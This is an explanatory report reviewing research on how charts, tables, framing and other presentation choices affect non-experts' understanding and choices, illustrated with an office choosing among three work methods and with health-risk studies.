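# How the visual presentation of options and trade-offs affects non-expert decisions

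## What is a presentation effect, and who is a non-expert?

People without special training often choose between options that somebody else has laid out for them. A patient compares two treatments in a leaflet, a household compares energy tariffs in a table, and an office manager picks a way of working from a dashboard or an AI-written summary. Whoever prepares the material decides which figures to include, which units and order to use, and whether to show the figures in a chart. Some of these decisions change what readers understand or choose, even when the underlying facts are the same. Such a change is a *presentation effect*.

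Researchers in psychology, medicine, weather forecasting and computer science have all studied presentation effects, but *Decision making with visualizations* (Padilla, Creem-Regehr and colleagues, 2018) points out that findings from one field seldom reach the others. This is partly why the vocabulary varies. In this report, a *display* is any visual arrangement of information about options, such as a chart, table, dashboard, infographic or row of product cards. Following Padilla and colleagues, a *decision* is a choice between two or more competing courses of action. *Framing* means describing or drawing the same facts so that one aspect stands out, as when a seller calls a method 98% correct and a critic calls it 2% wrong. *Choice architecture* is the way options are arranged for people, including their number, order and grouping, and which option applies if nobody does anything. *Steering*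 means moving people's choices towards a particular option through presentation, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, putting the cheapest plan on the left out of habit may steer people as effectively as putting it there to earn a commission.

### An office with three options

For example, an office might handle 1,200 forms a year. Option A is to keep its present method. Options B and C are faster but cost money, and C also leads to more mistakes.

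| | A (present method) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms per hour | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Hours per year | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| Added cost per year | $0 | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| Errors per 100 forms | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Errors per year | 24 | 24 | 36 |

No option wins on every row. To choose, the manager needs two more numbers, and neither is in the table: the value of an hour of staff time, *v*, and the cost of one error, *e*. With those, the yearly cost of each option is

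- A: 120*v* + 24*e*
- B: 80*v* + 24*e* + $1,500
- C: 40*v* + 36*e* + $3,000

Moving from A to B saves 40 hours, costs $1,500 and doesn't change the number of errors, so B is better than A when 40*v* exceeds $1,500, or *v* exceeds $37.50. Moving from B to C saves another 40 hours for another $1,500 but adds 12 errors a year, so C is better than B when 40*v* exceeds $1,500 + 12*e*, or *v* exceeds $37.50 + 0.3*e*. The office should keep A if *v* is below $37.50, choose C if *v* is above the higher threshold, and choose B if *v* is between the two. The range where B is best widens as errors get more expensive. If errors cost nothing, that range disappears and B is never the single best option.

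Suppose an hour is worth $45. If an error costs $20, the threshold for C is $43.50, and C costs least, at $5,520 a year against $5,580 for B. If an error costs $50, the threshold rises to $52.50, and B costs least, at $6,300, while A and C each cost $6,600. A manager who values an hour at $30 should change nothing.

Three sensible managers can therefore read the same table and choose three different options, so choosing C is not evidence that a display misled someone. It would be evidence if a manager with *v* at $45 and *e* at $50 picked B from one display and C from another. In the office example, a presentation effect on choice is a change in choice while *v* and *e* stay fixed.

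There is plenty of room for a presentation effect here, because C can be described in several ways that are all true. It is "three times as fast" as A, and it gets 97% of forms right. It also raises the error rate from 2 to 3 in 100, which is an increase of one percentage point (the *absolute difference*) or 50% (the *relative difference*). A salesman would choose different descriptions from a complaints officer.

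The definition is hard to apply because an experimenter can't observe the manager's *v* and *e* directly. One solution is to assign people to displays at random, so that the groups hold roughly the same spread of values. If more people then choose C from one display than from the other, the display caused the difference. This method detects the effect but doesn't show which group chose badly. Alternatively, the experimenter can stipulate the values ("an hour is worth $45 and an error costs you $50"), which makes B the right answer and C a mistake. But working out what one cares about is a large part of real decisions, and stipulating the values removes it. Most people have never put a dollar value on an error until asked. If a display prints "36 errors a year" in red and the manager starts to worry about errors, *e* has changed, and it is unclear whether the display distorted a preference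 or helped to form one. Any definition of a neutral display has to address that case.

### Comprehension, perceived size, intention and choice

Researchers comparing two displays of the office's options could ask people how many errors C would make in a year, which tests *comprehension*, or whether 3 errors in 100 seems like a lot, which measures *perceived size*. They could also ask which option people would take, which records a *stated intention*, or track what offices go on to buy, which is *actual choice*. A display may change any one of these without changing the others, so a claim that some format "works better" means little unless we know which one the researchers measured.

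Published work often blurs these distinctions. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results* (van der Mee, Schaper and colleagues, 2024) groups feelings about a result, how large it seems, whether the patient can tell if it is too high, and how much the patient likes the format under the heading "perception". The review defines these sub-types separately, but a reader who learns only that a format improved perception cannot tell whether patients understood more or just liked the page. The health informatics researcher Jessica Ancker and colleagues had already tried to make the terms consistent in *Taxonomies for synthesizing the evidence on communicating numbers in health* (2022), because inconsistent terminology was making studies seem to contradict each other when they did not.

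The group then used its categories to sort the experiments on showing health numbers to lay people. It indexed each result by the formats compared, the mental task and the outcome. One study comparing percentages, bar charts and icon arrays (grids of symbols, usually 100, with the affected cases coloured in) on recall, on finding the better treatment and on treatment choice therefore counts as nine findings. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) concluded in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* that no format is best for every outcome. For example, a relative difference has a larger effect than a pair of before-and-after probabilities on how effective something seems and on what people intend to do, but people do basic calculations more accurately from absolute probabilities. In the office, "50% more errors" should put the manager off C more than "2 in 100 against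 3 in 100" does, but the second wording should make it easier for her to work out that C would bring 12 more errors over the year.

There is also much more evidence on how formats affect perceptions and feelings than on how they affect intention and behaviour. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) looked at tasks in which people see a single probability. They collected 282 findings on how large a probability seems or how it makes people feel, and 67 on intention and behaviour combined. Several formats had moderate to strong evidence of changing perceptions, but only three had equally strong evidence of changing intention or behaviour: writing a chance as "1 in X", adding anecdotes, and framing in terms of gains or losses. Ancker and colleagues attribute the gap to studies measuring short-term responses rather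 than what people do later. This lack of research doesn't show that other formats have no effect on behaviour.

Studies measure actual choice less often than any other outcome. Of the 18 studies of laboratory results that van der Mee and colleagues found, all measured some kind of perception, only one measured action, and 16 used invented results. What participants say they would do about someone else's results is still informative, but it is weak evidence of what patients do, because the participants face no consequences.

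Researchers also divide comprehension into *gist*, the general meaning ("C makes more errors"), and *verbatim* knowledge of the figures ("3 in 100"). In *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, an experiment on survival rates after breast cancer treatment, 84% of the women who read a block of text answered all three gist questions correctly, as did 84% of those who saw a bar graph and 82% of those who saw an icon array. The shares who answered all four verbatim questions correctly were 42%, 36% and 30% respectively. Each group had between 55 and 87 women, so these percentages are rough, but the gist questions alone would have shown almost no difference between the three formats. Some reviewers define comprehension more narrowly. *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information* counts only answers to questions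 that require a quantity, and treats preference, satisfaction and intention as separate outcomes.

### Who counts as a non-expert

A *non-expert* is a person making a decision without training in the subject or in statistics, whatever their general education. The term applies to a particular decision, so a surgeon choosing a pension is a non-expert. Two measurable skills account for much of how non-experts differ.

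*Numeracy* is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. A typical test question is how many people out of 1,000 would get a disease if the chance of getting it is 10%. *Graph literacy matters* reports an estimate that about 30% of the US population has limited numeracy, and people with less schooling find numerical information harder still. In the office example, the equivalent question is how many errors C makes in 1,200 forms at a rate of 3 per 100. Somebody who cannot work out that the answer is 36 cannot weigh the errors against the hours, even if she has thought carefully about how much each matters to her.

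*Graph literacy* is the separate ability to read charts. The standard test has 13 items at three levels. *Limitations of the S-TOFHLA in measuring poor numeracy* illustrates these levels with a line graph of an invented disease. Reading the data means finding a value, such as the percentage of people who had the disease in 2000. Reading between the data means finding a relationship, such as the period when the disease spread faster. Reading beyond the data means projecting, for instance to 2010. On a chart of the office's hours, the three levels would be finding B's 80 hours, seeing that moving from A to B saves as much time as moving from B to C, and estimating the hours if the number of forms doubled.

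The two skills overlap less than one might expect. In the experiment reported in *The Lure of Beauty*, scores on the two tests correlated at only *r* = 0.25 among roughly 160 students at the University of Granada. However, the students averaged about 0.8 out of 1 on both tests, and correlations tend to be weaker when scores bunch near the top of a scale. The result supports treating the skills as distinct, but 0.25 probably understates how closely they are related in the general public.

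Graph literacy and numeracy affect how people look at a display as well as what they get out of it. *Misleading graphs in context* describes eye-tracking work finding that people with low graph literacy rely too heavily on spatial impressions (higher means more, steeper means faster), while people with high graph literacy spend longer on the axis labels and scale numbers. *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?* cites earlier studies finding that more numerate people tend to count the icons in an icon array, while less numerate people tend to take in the whole pattern.

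The labels "high" and "low" can mislead. The graph literacy test has no verified cut-off, so researchers often split their sample at the median, and "low graph literacy" then means the lower-scoring half of the participants. Other studies skip the test and ask people to rate themselves, as *Improving Debt Literacy by 2/3 Through Four Simple Infographics* did for both numeracy and graph literacy, but people's confidence with numbers can differ from their skill.

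Experts are also susceptible to presentation effects. Padilla and colleagues describe an experiment in which professional meteorologists, like novices, preferred realistic-looking maps to plainer ones, even though the realistic maps slowed people down and drew their attention to irrelevant detail. In another experiment, people experienced in statistics had to position two averages with error bars (lines that mark a range of uncertainty) so that the difference would be just statistically significant. Their answers were biased towards the second average's arbitrary starting position.

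### From looking to deciding

To explain how the way a number is drawn affects a decision, Padilla and colleagues built on a model of chart reading that the psychologist Steven Pinker published in 1990. They added a decision step and a role for *working memory*, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information for a short time.

Imagine the manager looking at a bar chart of yearly hours for A, B and C.

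1. *Attention.* Her eye goes to whatever stands out, perhaps the tallest bar or the only coloured one. This happens involuntarily and takes no working memory.
2. *Encoding.* She forms a visual description, a mental record of the shapes, lengths and colours.
3. *Matching.* She searches long-term memory for a *graph schema*, which is her knowledge of how a familiar type of chart works, and settles on the one most like what she sees. A bar chart schema includes the rule that a taller bar means a larger amount.
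4. *Message assembly.* Using the conventions in that schema, she turns the shapes into a conceptual message: C takes 40 hours.
5. *The conceptual question.* She came with something to find out. She searches the display for what the question requires and, if the answer is not there to be read off, transforms what she has by calculating or rearranging.
6. *Decision and behaviour.* She decides from the resulting message, and acts.

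The viewer can use working memory at every stage except the first, and the two routes through the model differ in how much of it she uses. On the fast route, which psychologists call Type 1 processing, she uses very little. On the slow route, Type 2, she deliberately holds figures in mind and works on them. Padilla and colleagues illustrate this with two bars, of heights 2.4 and 1.9, and ask whether their average is nearer to 2 or to 2.2. A viewer on the fast route sees that the midpoint lies near the prominent tick mark at 2 and answers 2. A viewer on the slow route reads off both values, averages them to get 2.15, and correctly answers 2.2.

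In the office example, how much a bar chart of hours helps the manager depends on her conceptual question. If she asks which option is quickest, the chart shows her the answer. If she asks whether the hours saved are worth the money, she has to find the costs, subtract the hours and divide $1,500 by 40. A designer can do that arithmetic for her by printing "$37.50 per hour saved". But heading the chart "Which option is fastest?" gives her a different question, and she may never consider her own.

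Only three of the four outcomes clearly fit the model. Comprehension tests measure the conceptual message, stated intention belongs to the decision step, and actual choice belongs to behaviour. Perceived size, the sense that 3 in 100 is a lot, has no obvious place in the model, which is awkward because many of the health experiments measure it.

From studies in medicine, finance, mapping and weather forecasting, Padilla and colleagues drew four findings that recur across fields.

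Displays direct people's attention involuntarily, which can mislead or help them. Stone, Yates and Parker asked people how much they would pay for improved tyres. Some saw icons for the accidents with each product, while the base of 5 million drivers appeared only in text. The icons made the standard tyre look twice as dangerous as the improved one, although the difference was tiny relative to 5 million drivers. People who saw the icons would pay $125 more for the improved tyre than people who read the same information as text. Salience can also help. Making the relevant feature stand out on weather maps drew people's eyes to it, but their judgements improved only after they had learned what the feature meant.

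The way a designer draws data can also create a bias, which Padilla and colleagues call a *visual-spatial bias*. Boundaries are the best-documented case. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around the likely paths of a storm, and some people conclude that the storm itself will grow. Replacing the cone with a sample of individual paths helped people judge the probabilities, but it introduced a new error because people also read meaning into the lines. They expected more damage at a place that one of the lines happened to cross than at a place nearer the storm's centre that no line touched.

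People decide faster and better when the display, their schema and the task match, which is called *cognitive fit*. When these don't match, people have to use working memory to reconcile them. For example, if a vertical axis has its high values at the bottom, readers must mentally flip it to see that a falling line means growth. In a financial task, people were faster with a graph when finding the month with the biggest gap between deposits and withdrawals, but faster with a table when reporting exact amounts. Poor fit slows some people more than others. People with less working memory capacity were slower than the rest when a network diagram suited the task badly, but not when it suited the task well.

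Knowledge can change these effects, but not reliably. Brief training led people to choose a map suited to their task over one that merely looked familiar. But when error bars showed the uncertainty around a forecast temperature, people mistook the ends of the bars for the day's high and low, even with a key that explained the correct reading.

One experiment suggests that slower thinking can correct for a bad display. Cheong and colleagues showed people maps of wildfire risk and asked whether they would stay in a house or leave. The style of the map affected the decision when people had 5 seconds to answer, but not when they had 30. The temperature forecasts suggest otherwise, since the misreading persisted even though the key gave people the knowledge they needed. Padilla and colleagues suspect that visual-spatial biases begin at the stage of attention and affect every stage after it. This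 is a plausible reading of the two results, but they explicitly offer it as speculation. They also chose their studies to illustrate the model, and included only static, two-dimensional displays.

Few studies have directly tested the two routes. One method is to have people remember a pattern or count backwards while they use a chart. If their decisions get slower or worse, the chart was taking up working memory. Padilla and colleagues knew of only one study that had tried this with decisions made from a visualization. They also could not explain how people select a schema, or predict which display will fit which task beyond broad categories such as spatial and verbal. In *From Psychology Enabled Visualization to Visualization Enabled Psychology*, which followed a December 2025 seminar of psychologists and visualization researchers, Borgo, Chen and colleagues (2026) were still calling for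 explanations of why a design works, for whom and under what conditions. They also called for studies that measure trust, confidence and behaviour as well as accuracy.

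## Do charts help non-experts understand their options?

Charts help with some tasks more than others. Adding a chart to printed numbers makes it easier to work out the difference between two risks, and a tidy chart can make it easier to see which risk is higher. Experiments have not shown that charts are reliably better than a table or well-organised text for finding a single figure or grasping the main point.

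### Tables for values, graphs for patterns

By the end of the 1980s, researchers had compared graphs with tables many times and got contradictory results. In 1991 the information systems researcher Iris Vessey argued that much of the contradiction came from failing to distinguish between two kinds of task. Symbolic tasks require an exact value ("how many hours a year does B take?"), while spatial tasks require a relationship between values ("does each step up save the same amount of time?"). Tables suit symbolic tasks and graphs suit spatial ones. This match is the *cognitive fit* described earlier. Without it, the office manager has to turn a bar's height back into a number, or picture the relationship from a column of figures.

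Results from outside medicine broadly support the idea that charts can help if they suit the task. The systematic review *The effects of visualization on judgment and decision-making* (Eberhard, 2021) concluded that visualizations can improve the quality and speed of decisions, with more mixed effects on confidence. The results depended partly on the task and the user.

A health experiment by Hawley and colleagues came out much as Vessey would predict. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports that people answered questions about the number of patients affected better from a table than from icon arrays, bar charts or pie charts. But they did worse with the table when they had to identify differences between numbers.

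Cognitive fit is less useful when one person has several tasks. The office manager needs exact figures to calculate what an option costs, and she also needs to see how the options compare. With only three options, she can probably see most of the pattern in the table, so a graph would add less than it would with thirty.

### How the largest review grades its evidence

Ancker and colleagues' paper is part of the Making Numbers Meaningful review, which found 316 articles on communicating probabilities to lay people. A companion paper, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), covers differences between probabilities, such as the effect of a treatment.

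The reviewers graded the evidence in two steps. Two experts first gave each finding a credibility score from 1 to 10, based on sample size, statistical methods, whether the displays were comparable and whether the questions measured what they claimed to measure. Findings that scored 4 or less did not count towards any conclusion. The team then graded each conclusion by the credibility of the remaining findings and how well they agreed:

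- *Strong*: at least two findings, nearly all pointing the same way, with at least one of high credibility.
- *Moderate*: similar agreement among findings of moderate credibility, or looser agreement among better ones.
- *Weak*: a single high-credibility finding, or looser agreement among moderate ones.
- *Insufficient*: too little credible research, or significant results in opposite directions.

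A "weak" grade can therefore reflect one excellent experiment that nobody has repeated. The grades also don't measure the size of an effect, because the reviewers counted the statistically significant results in each direction but didn't average the effect sizes. A designer can learn from a "strong" grade that a format helps, but not whether it helps one reader in three or one in fifty.

Most of the evidence falls in the bottom two grades. Ancker and colleagues collected 218 findings on how well people understand single probabilities, and Benda and colleagues collected 53 on how well they understand differences between probabilities. The table lists the main comparisons in which one format did better.

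| Task | What helped | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or remembering one value | Icon arrays of human figures instead of blocks | Strong |
| | Numbers in a table instead of in sentences | Weak |
| Picking the highest or lowest | Survival curves instead of mortality curves | Strong |
| | Icon arrays with affected cases grouped instead of scattered | Moderate |
| | Adding part-to-whole icon arrays to numbers | Weak |
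| Placing a value in a category | Labels such as "normal", or the population average | Weak |
| Calculating with single probabilities | Rates with the same denominator | Strong |
| | A graphic and numbers together | Moderate |
| Calculating a difference | "5 in 100" instead of "5%" or "1 in 20" | Strong |
| | Adding icon arrays or bar charts to numbers | Strong |

### Reading, comparing and calculating

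The reviewers could not say whether numbers or graphics work better for reading or remembering one value, because the eleven findings that compared them conflicted. Of five more findings on adding a *part-to-whole* icon array, which shows affected cases among all cases, to a written rate, two showed an improvement, two showed no difference and one showed worse recall. The evidence against *numerator-only* graphics, which show the affected cases alone, is more consistent but still weak. Adding a row of nine icons to "9 in 100" made it harder for people to answer questions about the probability.

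The guide *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* recommends statements such as "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" leaves out whom the figure applies to, and so would a chart based on that sentence.

When people compare two probabilities, the arrangement of a chart can matter more than its type. They identify the larger one more easily when an icon array groups the coloured icons together than when it scatters them. However, the experiments did not establish that icon arrays, bar charts or any other type is best overall. How the outcome is framed can also matter. In one experiment, people picked the most effective option more easily when bars showed percentage points of improvement rather than reduction. In another, they did better when shown the percentage who died rather than the percentage who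 survived, perhaps because 10% and 20% look further apart than 90% and 80%.

The best evidence for charts is that people calculate the difference between two probabilities more accurately when they have an icon array or bar chart as well as the numbers. This is a "strong" conclusion under the review's rules, but all three findings behind it come from the same research team. The benefit may be greatest among people with high graph literacy, or limited to them.

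Rates also work better than percentages for calculating a difference. Four high-credibility findings favoured rates, and one smaller study found neither format better. But in a large experiment by Woloshin and Schwartz, people answered questions about differences better from percentages. The office's "3 in 100" may be better if the manager has to work out the yearly errors herself, and "3%" may be better if she only has to look up the rate. Both review papers advise designers to do the arithmetic for the reader, which would make the choice of format less important.

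There is less research on whether charts help people grasp the overall message. Waters and colleagues found that people more often recognised that a drug lowered their total chance of disease with icon arrays than with percentages alone. Bar charts did about as well as icon arrays. Wolfe and colleagues tested whether women could recognise two similar probabilities as roughly equal. Adding a bar chart did not help, but adding a short explanation of when a difference matters did. The explanation used the example of a millimetre, which matters during surgery but not when comparing two people's heights. Each result is a single finding of moderate credibility, so neither supports a general rule. But the second suggests that a chart can show the manager that C's error rate is one percentage point higher than B's without helping her judge whether one point is a lot.

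### Testing charts against text

*Effect of different visual presentations on the public's comprehension of prognostic information* (Abukmail, Bakhit and colleagues, 2023) reports two online trials in Australia that randomly assigned people to text alone, a bar graph, a line graph or a pictograph (also called an icon array). Trial A (417 people analysed) described how children recover from a middle ear infection with and without antibiotics. Trial B (433 people analysed) described recovery from tennis elbow after waiting, physiotherapy or a steroid injection. Participants could see the display while they answered six questions that tested whether they could extract numbers, compare options and use the information.

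| Mean score out of 6 | Text | Bar graph | Line graph | Pictograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 3.71 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 4.25 |
| Trial B | 3.74 | 3.95 | 3.96 | 4.23 |
| Adjusted gain over text, trial A | | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Adjusted gain over text, trial B | | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

The researchers concluded that no graph was better than text. Because they made three comparisons in each trial, they required a *p* value below 0.016 for significance. The pictograph met that threshold in trial A at first (*p* = 0.011), but 78% of its group happened to have adequate health literacy, compared with 58% of the text group. Adjusting for age, education and health literacy raised *p* to 0.031. In trial B, *p* was 0.046.

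Scores were still about 0.4 of a question higher with the pictograph than with text in both trials, which involved different people and different conditions. Two independent results of nearly the same size are better evidence of a small benefit than either alone. The researchers also called the three graphs equivalent, but their definition allowed differences of up to one point out of six, or about 17% of the scale. The trials therefore rule out a large advantage for any of the graphs over the others, but not a small one.

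The Dutch study of breast cancer information also found no advantage for charts. In its first experiment, with 219 women, neither the bar graph nor the icon array improved understanding of survival rates compared with the text block. Women with higher health literacy had 2.66 times the odds of a better gist score, and no format eliminated that difference.

In a second experiment, 282 women saw the text block of survival rates together with one of five presentations of side effects. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* reports no significant difference between the five groups in how well they understood the trade-off between survival and side effects. All three questions about the trade-off were answered correctly by 52% of the women who saw a plain list with no probabilities, compared with 35% to 45% in the other groups. Format did affect how informed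 some women felt. Among those who saw a chart of the probabilities without descriptions of the side effects, women with lower health literacy rated themselves better informed than women with higher health literacy (4.40 against 3.89 out of 5). However, their comprehension scores did not indicate that the chart had helped them understand more.

*Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* (Scalia, Schubbe and colleagues, 2021) tested the two charts on 407 people, recruited online so that about half had high numeracy and graph literacy. Each person saw one chart showing the five-year risks of stroke and death after surgery, a stent or medication for a blocked neck artery. People counted as having high understanding only if they correctly answered all three questions about which treatment had the highest or lowest risk. In the icon array group 61% did so, compared with 59% in the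 bar graph group. With about 200 people in each group, that difference has a margin of error of almost ten percentage points in either direction. The trial had no text-only group, so it cannot show whether either chart helped.

### Why the results conflict

One reason is that the Dutch comparison text gave each treatment its own box, followed established advice on presenting probabilities, and needed no legend. A chart has less room to improve on such a text than on a dense paragraph. In some experiments that appear to show the benefit of a picture, part of that benefit may come from separating the options and lining up their figures, which a table also does.

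Many charts also contain the numbers they are supposed to replace. Scalia and colleagues printed the numbers beside their icon arrays and above their bars, so participants could answer at least two of the three questions by comparing those numbers. Similar scores are therefore unsurprising. The experiment shows that two well-labelled displays performed alike, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of the shapes themselves.

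Combining different tasks into one score hides other differences. If a graph helps people compare options but makes exact values harder to read, the gain and the loss may cancel out on a test that mixes both kinds of question. Abukmail and colleagues used six varied questions to measure overall comprehension, which suits a designer who wants one format for general use but is a poor test of cognitive fit.

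Differences in chart design may explain more of the conflicts between studies. For example, one icon array may scatter blocks at random while another groups human figures. But even similar studies sometimes conflict. Tait and colleagues found in one experiment that people answered questions about a drug's effects better with icon arrays than with tables, and in another experiment of similar design that tables were better.

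The Dutch study could also easily have failed to detect an advantage as small as the pictograph's in Australia, which was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The Dutch researchers had chosen their sample size to detect medium-sized effects.

Reading a chart is itself a skill, so a chart may help someone with low numeracy and high graph literacy but may only add a second obstacle for someone who finds both difficult. The calculation experiments in the Making Numbers Meaningful review are consistent with this, since charts helped most, or only, when graph literacy was high. Scalia and colleagues, however, found no difference between their two charts at either level of skill. They combined numeracy and graph literacy into one score and counted anyone who missed even one of the seven items as low, so they could not identify people who were good at one and poor at the other. The Making Numbers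 Meaningful reviewers could not settle the question either, because too few comparable studies reported separate results for such groups.

Asking people which format they prefer is a poor substitute for testing how well they understand it. In trial A, the group that used the pictograph had the highest score, but only 14% of the Australians ranked it first. Bar graphs were the most popular at 33%, followed by text at 30%. *Too Worried to Judge* reports that people rated medical probabilities shown as icons easier to understand than written frequencies. The icons also made people more sensitive to differences in probability, so the format that people found easier also improved their understanding. The Australian and Dutch results show that this is not always so.

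### Do people remember charts better than text?

The evidence is mixed on whether people remember a probability better from a picture. Ancker and colleagues describe one experiment in which people recalled more from an icon array or a speedometer-style graphic than from a percentage alone, and another in which adding icon arrays to numbers made recall worse. When Hamstra and colleagues showed people probabilities that changed over time, recall was similar for line graphs, pie charts, bar charts and icon arrays.

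There is better evidence that making the information simpler or more concrete helps. People remember a risk more easily when a chart shows it with human figures rather than blocks. In a large experiment by Witteman and colleagues, people remembered a cancer risk best when it was a whole-number percentage and less well with each added decimal place, so 10% should be easier to remember than 9.966%. Bonner and colleagues found that two weeks later people remembered a "heart age", which expresses cardiovascular risk as an age in years, better than a percentage.

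Even these findings may be weak evidence about memory over longer periods. Many researchers did not report whether participants could still see the display when they answered, so the reviewers had to group finding a number together with remembering it. The Australian and Dutch participants could see the display throughout. In another study, people remembered so little of any format after a month that the reviewers could not use the recall results to compare formats. For a decision that takes weeks, letting people keep the display is probably safer than relying on a memorable chart.

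### Showing uncertainty

Most figures about the future are estimates, and a display can show this with a range, such as "8 to 12%" instead of "10%". Ranges may make questions about a probability harder to answer, but the evidence is weak, with only three findings. In the most credible one, people answered more accurately from a single percentage than from a range. But those who saw the range had to report its maximum, which is a slightly different task. A smaller study using pie charts found no effect on recall.

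People score higher on these tests when they see single figures because the task is to find a number. The tests don't measure whether people realise that the number could be wrong, which is the reason for showing a range. If the office's supplier estimates C's error rate at 3 in 100 from a short trial, the true rate could be 2, the same as B's, or 4. A manager who sees only "3" will do better on a comprehension test but may be more confident than she should be.

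Showing uncertainty on a chart creates further problems, as with the misread temperature bars and storm cones described earlier. In a test of reports on breast cancer recurrence, adding confidence intervals (ranges of plausible values) did not appear to affect whether women could place their risk in the right category. That is one moderate finding, and Ancker and colleagues found no studies on how displays of uncertainty affect people's ability to pick the larger of two probabilities. Printing the best estimate prominently, with the range beside it in words, might be a sensible compromise, but these experiments have not established that it works.

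### Animated and interactive charts

Many people now see their options on a screen, where charts can be animated or interactive. But only 13 of the 218 findings on single probabilities and 2 of the 53 on differences concern such charts, and most of those findings show no benefit.

Fraenkel and colleagues compared three displays: a rate with a still icon array, a spinner that people could turn, and an animated slide show of people who were and were not affected. The still display led to better recall than the spinner or the slide show. In another experiment, people were better at choosing the therapy with the lowest risk when they saw still icon arrays and rates than when they had to draw the probability themselves. Several kinds of animated icon array did not help people identify larger or equal probabilities, and some made them worse at it. Giving people a personal avatar, or making it move,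 did not affect recall.

One experiment, by Okan and colleagues, did find that people calculated more accurately when icon arrays were animated and came with questthat prompted them to reflect. The improvement came from the combination, so the questions may explain much of it. A small trial by Housten and colleagues found no effect of animation alone on calculation.

These experiments tested spinners, avatars and moving icons. A spinner's failure is not a good reason to dismiss dashboards, which are very different because they let people sort options, hide columns or enter their own values. With such a dashboard, an office manager could type in what an hour is worth and see the yearly costs change without doing the arithmetic.

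### Does better understanding change choices?

Patient decision aids describe the options for a medical decision and their benefits and harms, often with charts. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) compared them with usual care across 209 studies and 107,698 people. People who used an aid scored 11.9 points higher out of 100 on knowledge. They were 1.94 times as likely to perceive risks accurately and 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, although the evidence for the last result was less certain.

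These benefits are larger and more consistent than those in the chart experiments, but they come from comparing decision aids with usual care. A decision aid may explain the condition, list the options and help patients work out what matters to them, while usual care may include none of this. The results show that organised information helps, but not how much the charts contribute.

Better-informed people do not all move towards the same option. The 2017 edition of the Cochrane review found that decision aids made people somewhat less likely to choose major elective surgery (risk ratio 0.86, confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00), while effects on other choices varied. One would expect this if patients have different values. A rise in choices that match those values is a better sign of success than a shift towards any particular treatment.

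In the Australian trials, people's intentions changed after they read the information, but there was no clear difference between formats. The share who would give a child antibiotics rose from 65% to 72%, and the share who would wait and see with tennis elbow fell from 52% to 39%. Every group received the information, so the trials cannot prove that it caused these changes. The displays also described recovery without mentioning the harms of treatment, so even people who understood them fully could have lacked information they needed to choose. The researchers acknowledge that this omission may have influenced people's answers.

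## Which ways of showing risks and benefits change what people choose?

In the Australian trials, people's intentions barely depended on which chart they saw. Other changes to a display have clearer effects. People react more strongly to a difference between two risks when they read it as a relative change, when a picture leaves out the unaffected cases, or when a story about one person accompanies the numbers.

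*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) covers 205 findings from 101 studies of how people respond to a difference between probabilities, such as the effect of a drug. Of the findings, 94 are about intention or behaviour, and 50 are about how large or worrying the difference seems. The table combines the paper's conclusions with those of Ancker and colleagues on single probabilities, using the grades described earlier. Numbers in brackets are counts of findings.

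| Change in format | Perceived size or concern | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Relative difference instead of two rates | Larger: strong (2) | Stronger: strong (17) |
| Numerator-only instead of part-to-whole graphic | Larger: strong (7) | Stronger: strong (4) |
| Numerator-only graphic instead of numbers | Larger: moderate (6) | Stronger: strong (6) |
| Baseline plus increment instead of two rates | Less concern: moderate (2) | Unclear |
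| "1 in X" instead of a percentage or "10 in 100" | Single chance seems larger: strong (22) | Unclear for differences (1) |
| Benefit worded as less harm instead of more success | Not studied for differences | Stronger: strong (3) |
| Adding anecdotes | Harm in the story seems likelier: moderate (4) | Shifts choice: strong (2) |
| Adding what most others chose | Unclear | Shifts choice: strong (2) |

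These experiments measured whether a difference seemed larger in one format than in another. The larger impression may be closer to the truth or further from it.

### Relative and absolute differences

A relative difference leaves out the starting rate. A rise from 2 to 3 in 100 and a rise from 2 to 3 in a million are both "50% more", although the first adds one case per hundred and the second one per million. The obvious explanation for the effect is that people respond to the 50% without considering the starting rate.

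The evidence on intention is unusually consistent. In 14 of the 17 findings, people were more inclined to act when they saw a relative difference than when they saw a pair of rates or the absolute difference between them. The other three found no significant effect. In many of these experiments, the relative figure appeared alongside other statistics. In one experiment on perceived effect size, adding a relative reduction to before-and-after percentages made the treatment seem more effective. Showing both kinds of figure therefore probably doesn't cancel the effect of the relative one.

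An earlier review of 91 studies, *Evidence based risk communication systematic review*, similarly found that people were more accurate with absolute risk reductions than with relative ones, and seemed less likely to be persuaded by them to accept a therapy. *Medicines and society* (2025), an article on overprescribing, reports that patients are often less likely to accept preventive medicines when they read the benefits in absolute terms. Whether that is an improvement depends on the patient. Some will decline because they now see how small the benefit is, but others who would have valued even a small benefit may also be put off.

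In six of seven findings, people were less inclined to accept a treatment when its benefit was given as the *number needed to treat* than when it was given in most other formats. This absolute format is 1 divided by the absolute difference. If a drug cuts deaths from 10 in 100 to 5 in 100, the difference is 0.05, so 20 people must take the drug to prevent one death. Perhaps people reason that 19 of the 20 will gain nothing. But the earlier review also found that this format reduces understanding, so some of the reluctance may be confusion.

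### Graphics that leave out the unaffected cases

A graphic that shows only the numerator, the people affected, has much the same effect as a relative difference. If a treatment reduces the number of people affected from 10 in 100 to 5 in 100, readers of such a graphic compare a row of ten icons with a row of five, and one row is twice as long. If the graphic also shows the 90 and 95 people who are unaffected, the two pictures look much more alike. The icons in the tyre experiment described earlier showed only the people affected.

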